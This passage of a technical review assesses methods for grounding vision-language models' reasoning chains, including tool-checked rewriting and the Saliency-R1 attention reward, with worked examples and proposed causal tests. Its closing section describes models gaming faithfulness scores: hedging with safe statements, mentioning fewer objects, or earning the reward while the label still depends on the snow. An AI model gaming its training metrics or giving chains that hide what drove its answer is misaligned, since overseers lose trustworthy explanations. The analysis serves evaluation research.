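The average chain score over four test sets rose from 48.2% to 58.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 46.6% to 56.9% for InternVL3-8B and from 45.7% to 51.7% for a LLaVA model. On RealWorldQA, one of the test sets, Qwen's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.5%, while the other two models' accuracy changed by less than half a point. The extra work increased Qwen's average response time from 4.7 to 14.0 seconds.

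The rise in the chain score is unsurprising because the same tools guided the rewriting and scored the result. It is more surprising that the scores stayed below 60%, since the models were instructed to mention only objects that had passed. Either the models often failed to follow this instruction, or the scoring counted words that the tools couldn't locate. The 25 participants in the validation study checked only whether the text mentioned the listed objects, not whether the images contained them.

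The check covers objects but not their properties, which is a larger problem for fine-grained classification. It would accept "black wings" in a description of a cardinal because the bird has wings. It would even miss an error Li and colleagues use to motivate their work, in which a model calls a black bicycle yellow. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding checks for attributes and relations.

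Their evidence for better faithfulness in the causal sense is indirect. They suggest that the stable or improved accuracy supports a link between grounding and behavioral faithfulness, but a model can give right answers for reasons that its chain omits. They describe a suitable test, removing the evidence that a chain cites to see whether the answer changes, but did not run it.

### Rewarding attention to the right region

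*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself. The method traces how information flows from the image through the reasoning chain to the answer, and rewards the model if that information comes from the region that people marked as relevant.

The tracing combines two sets of attention weights. $A_{vt}$ describes how strongly each word of the chain draws on each part of the image, and $A_{ta}$ how strongly the answer draws on each word of the chain. Their product follows only the routes that pass through the chain:

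$$\tilde{A}_{va} = A_{vt}\, A_{ta}$$

Suppose the chain is "red, crested", the answer is "cardinal", and the image has two parts, the bird and the snow. The weights are invented:

| | "Red" | "Crested" |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on the bird | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Draws on the snow | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight in the answer | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The flow from the bird is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the flow from the snow is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. The full method also takes into account how much each route raises the score of the answer words, and ignores negative contributions. The alignment score is the share of the resulting map that lies inside the marked box:

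$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{map values inside the box}}{\text{map values in the whole image}}$$

With a box around the bird, the score is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Training adds this score to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

The score is a ratio, so the total amount of information flowing through the chain cancels out. If the answer drew only a tenth as much on each word, the flows would be 0.036 and 0.012, and the score would still be 0.75. The model could take nearly everything it needs for the label directly from the snow and earn the same reward. This contradicts Gong and colleagues' argument that a chain the model bypasses will get a low score because little information flows through it.

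They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 272,881 written chains and then, with the new alignment reward, on 8,080 questions with marked boxes. On held-out questions, the average share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% for the original model to 30.1% for the trained one. The same training without the reward reached 25.3%, so the reward accounts for just under half of the gain. Because the reward is essentially this same measure, the result mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

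The effect on accuracy is more informative. The alignment reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points across nine sets of questions about pictures. A version trained with only the alignment reward, and none for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method. Attending to the relevant region therefore seems to help the model answer correctly, although this doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning chain.

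Gong and colleagues ran a causal test of their maps on image captions written by a smaller model. They removed the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how likely the model still found its own caption, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the original. The score fell to 71.0 with their maps and 76.4 with the next-best method, so their maps picked out pixels that mattered more. But the model wrote these captions without a reasoning chain, so the result supports the maps for single words, not the tracing from image to chain to answer.

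Some of the training images came from CUB, but they were used for questions, and the evaluation did not include species classification. A box around the whole bird could discourage a model from relying on snow in the background. It could not teach the model to mention the crest instead of the wings, since both are inside the box, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the words are true. Because the boxes record where people would look, a model that uses the snow and reports it would also receive a lower reward than one whose chain draws on the bird.

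### When the score becomes the goal

Training on a score rewards anything that improves it, so an explanation can score better while the process that decides the label stays the same. A model can lower its UPR by sticking to safe statements such as "the bird is on a branch", and raise its object score by mentioning fewer objects. An alignment reward may change only the attention it measures.

Uppaal and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and Li and colleagues avoid part of this risk because they don't train the model, so it can't learn to exploit their scores. Their methods still select for text that passes a check, and the reader sees only the corrected version. A developer should therefore keep the original chain and record whether the label changed when the text did. If "black wings" becomes "red wings" and the label stays "scarlet tanager", the label may not depend on the sentence.

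A trained model needs a test that played no part in its training. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs of cardinals in snow, and an image editor then replaces the snow with leaves. The results are invented:

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False perception sentences | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Labels that change when leaves replace the snow | 30 | 30 | 8 |

Grounding improves equally in both outcomes. In outcome A, the model relies on the snow as much as before, so a chain that mentions only the bird is no more faithful. In outcome B, the model relies on the snow less, so the same chain leaves out less of what influenced the label. A concept swap in the text would still be needed to test whether the label also depends on what the chain says about the bird.
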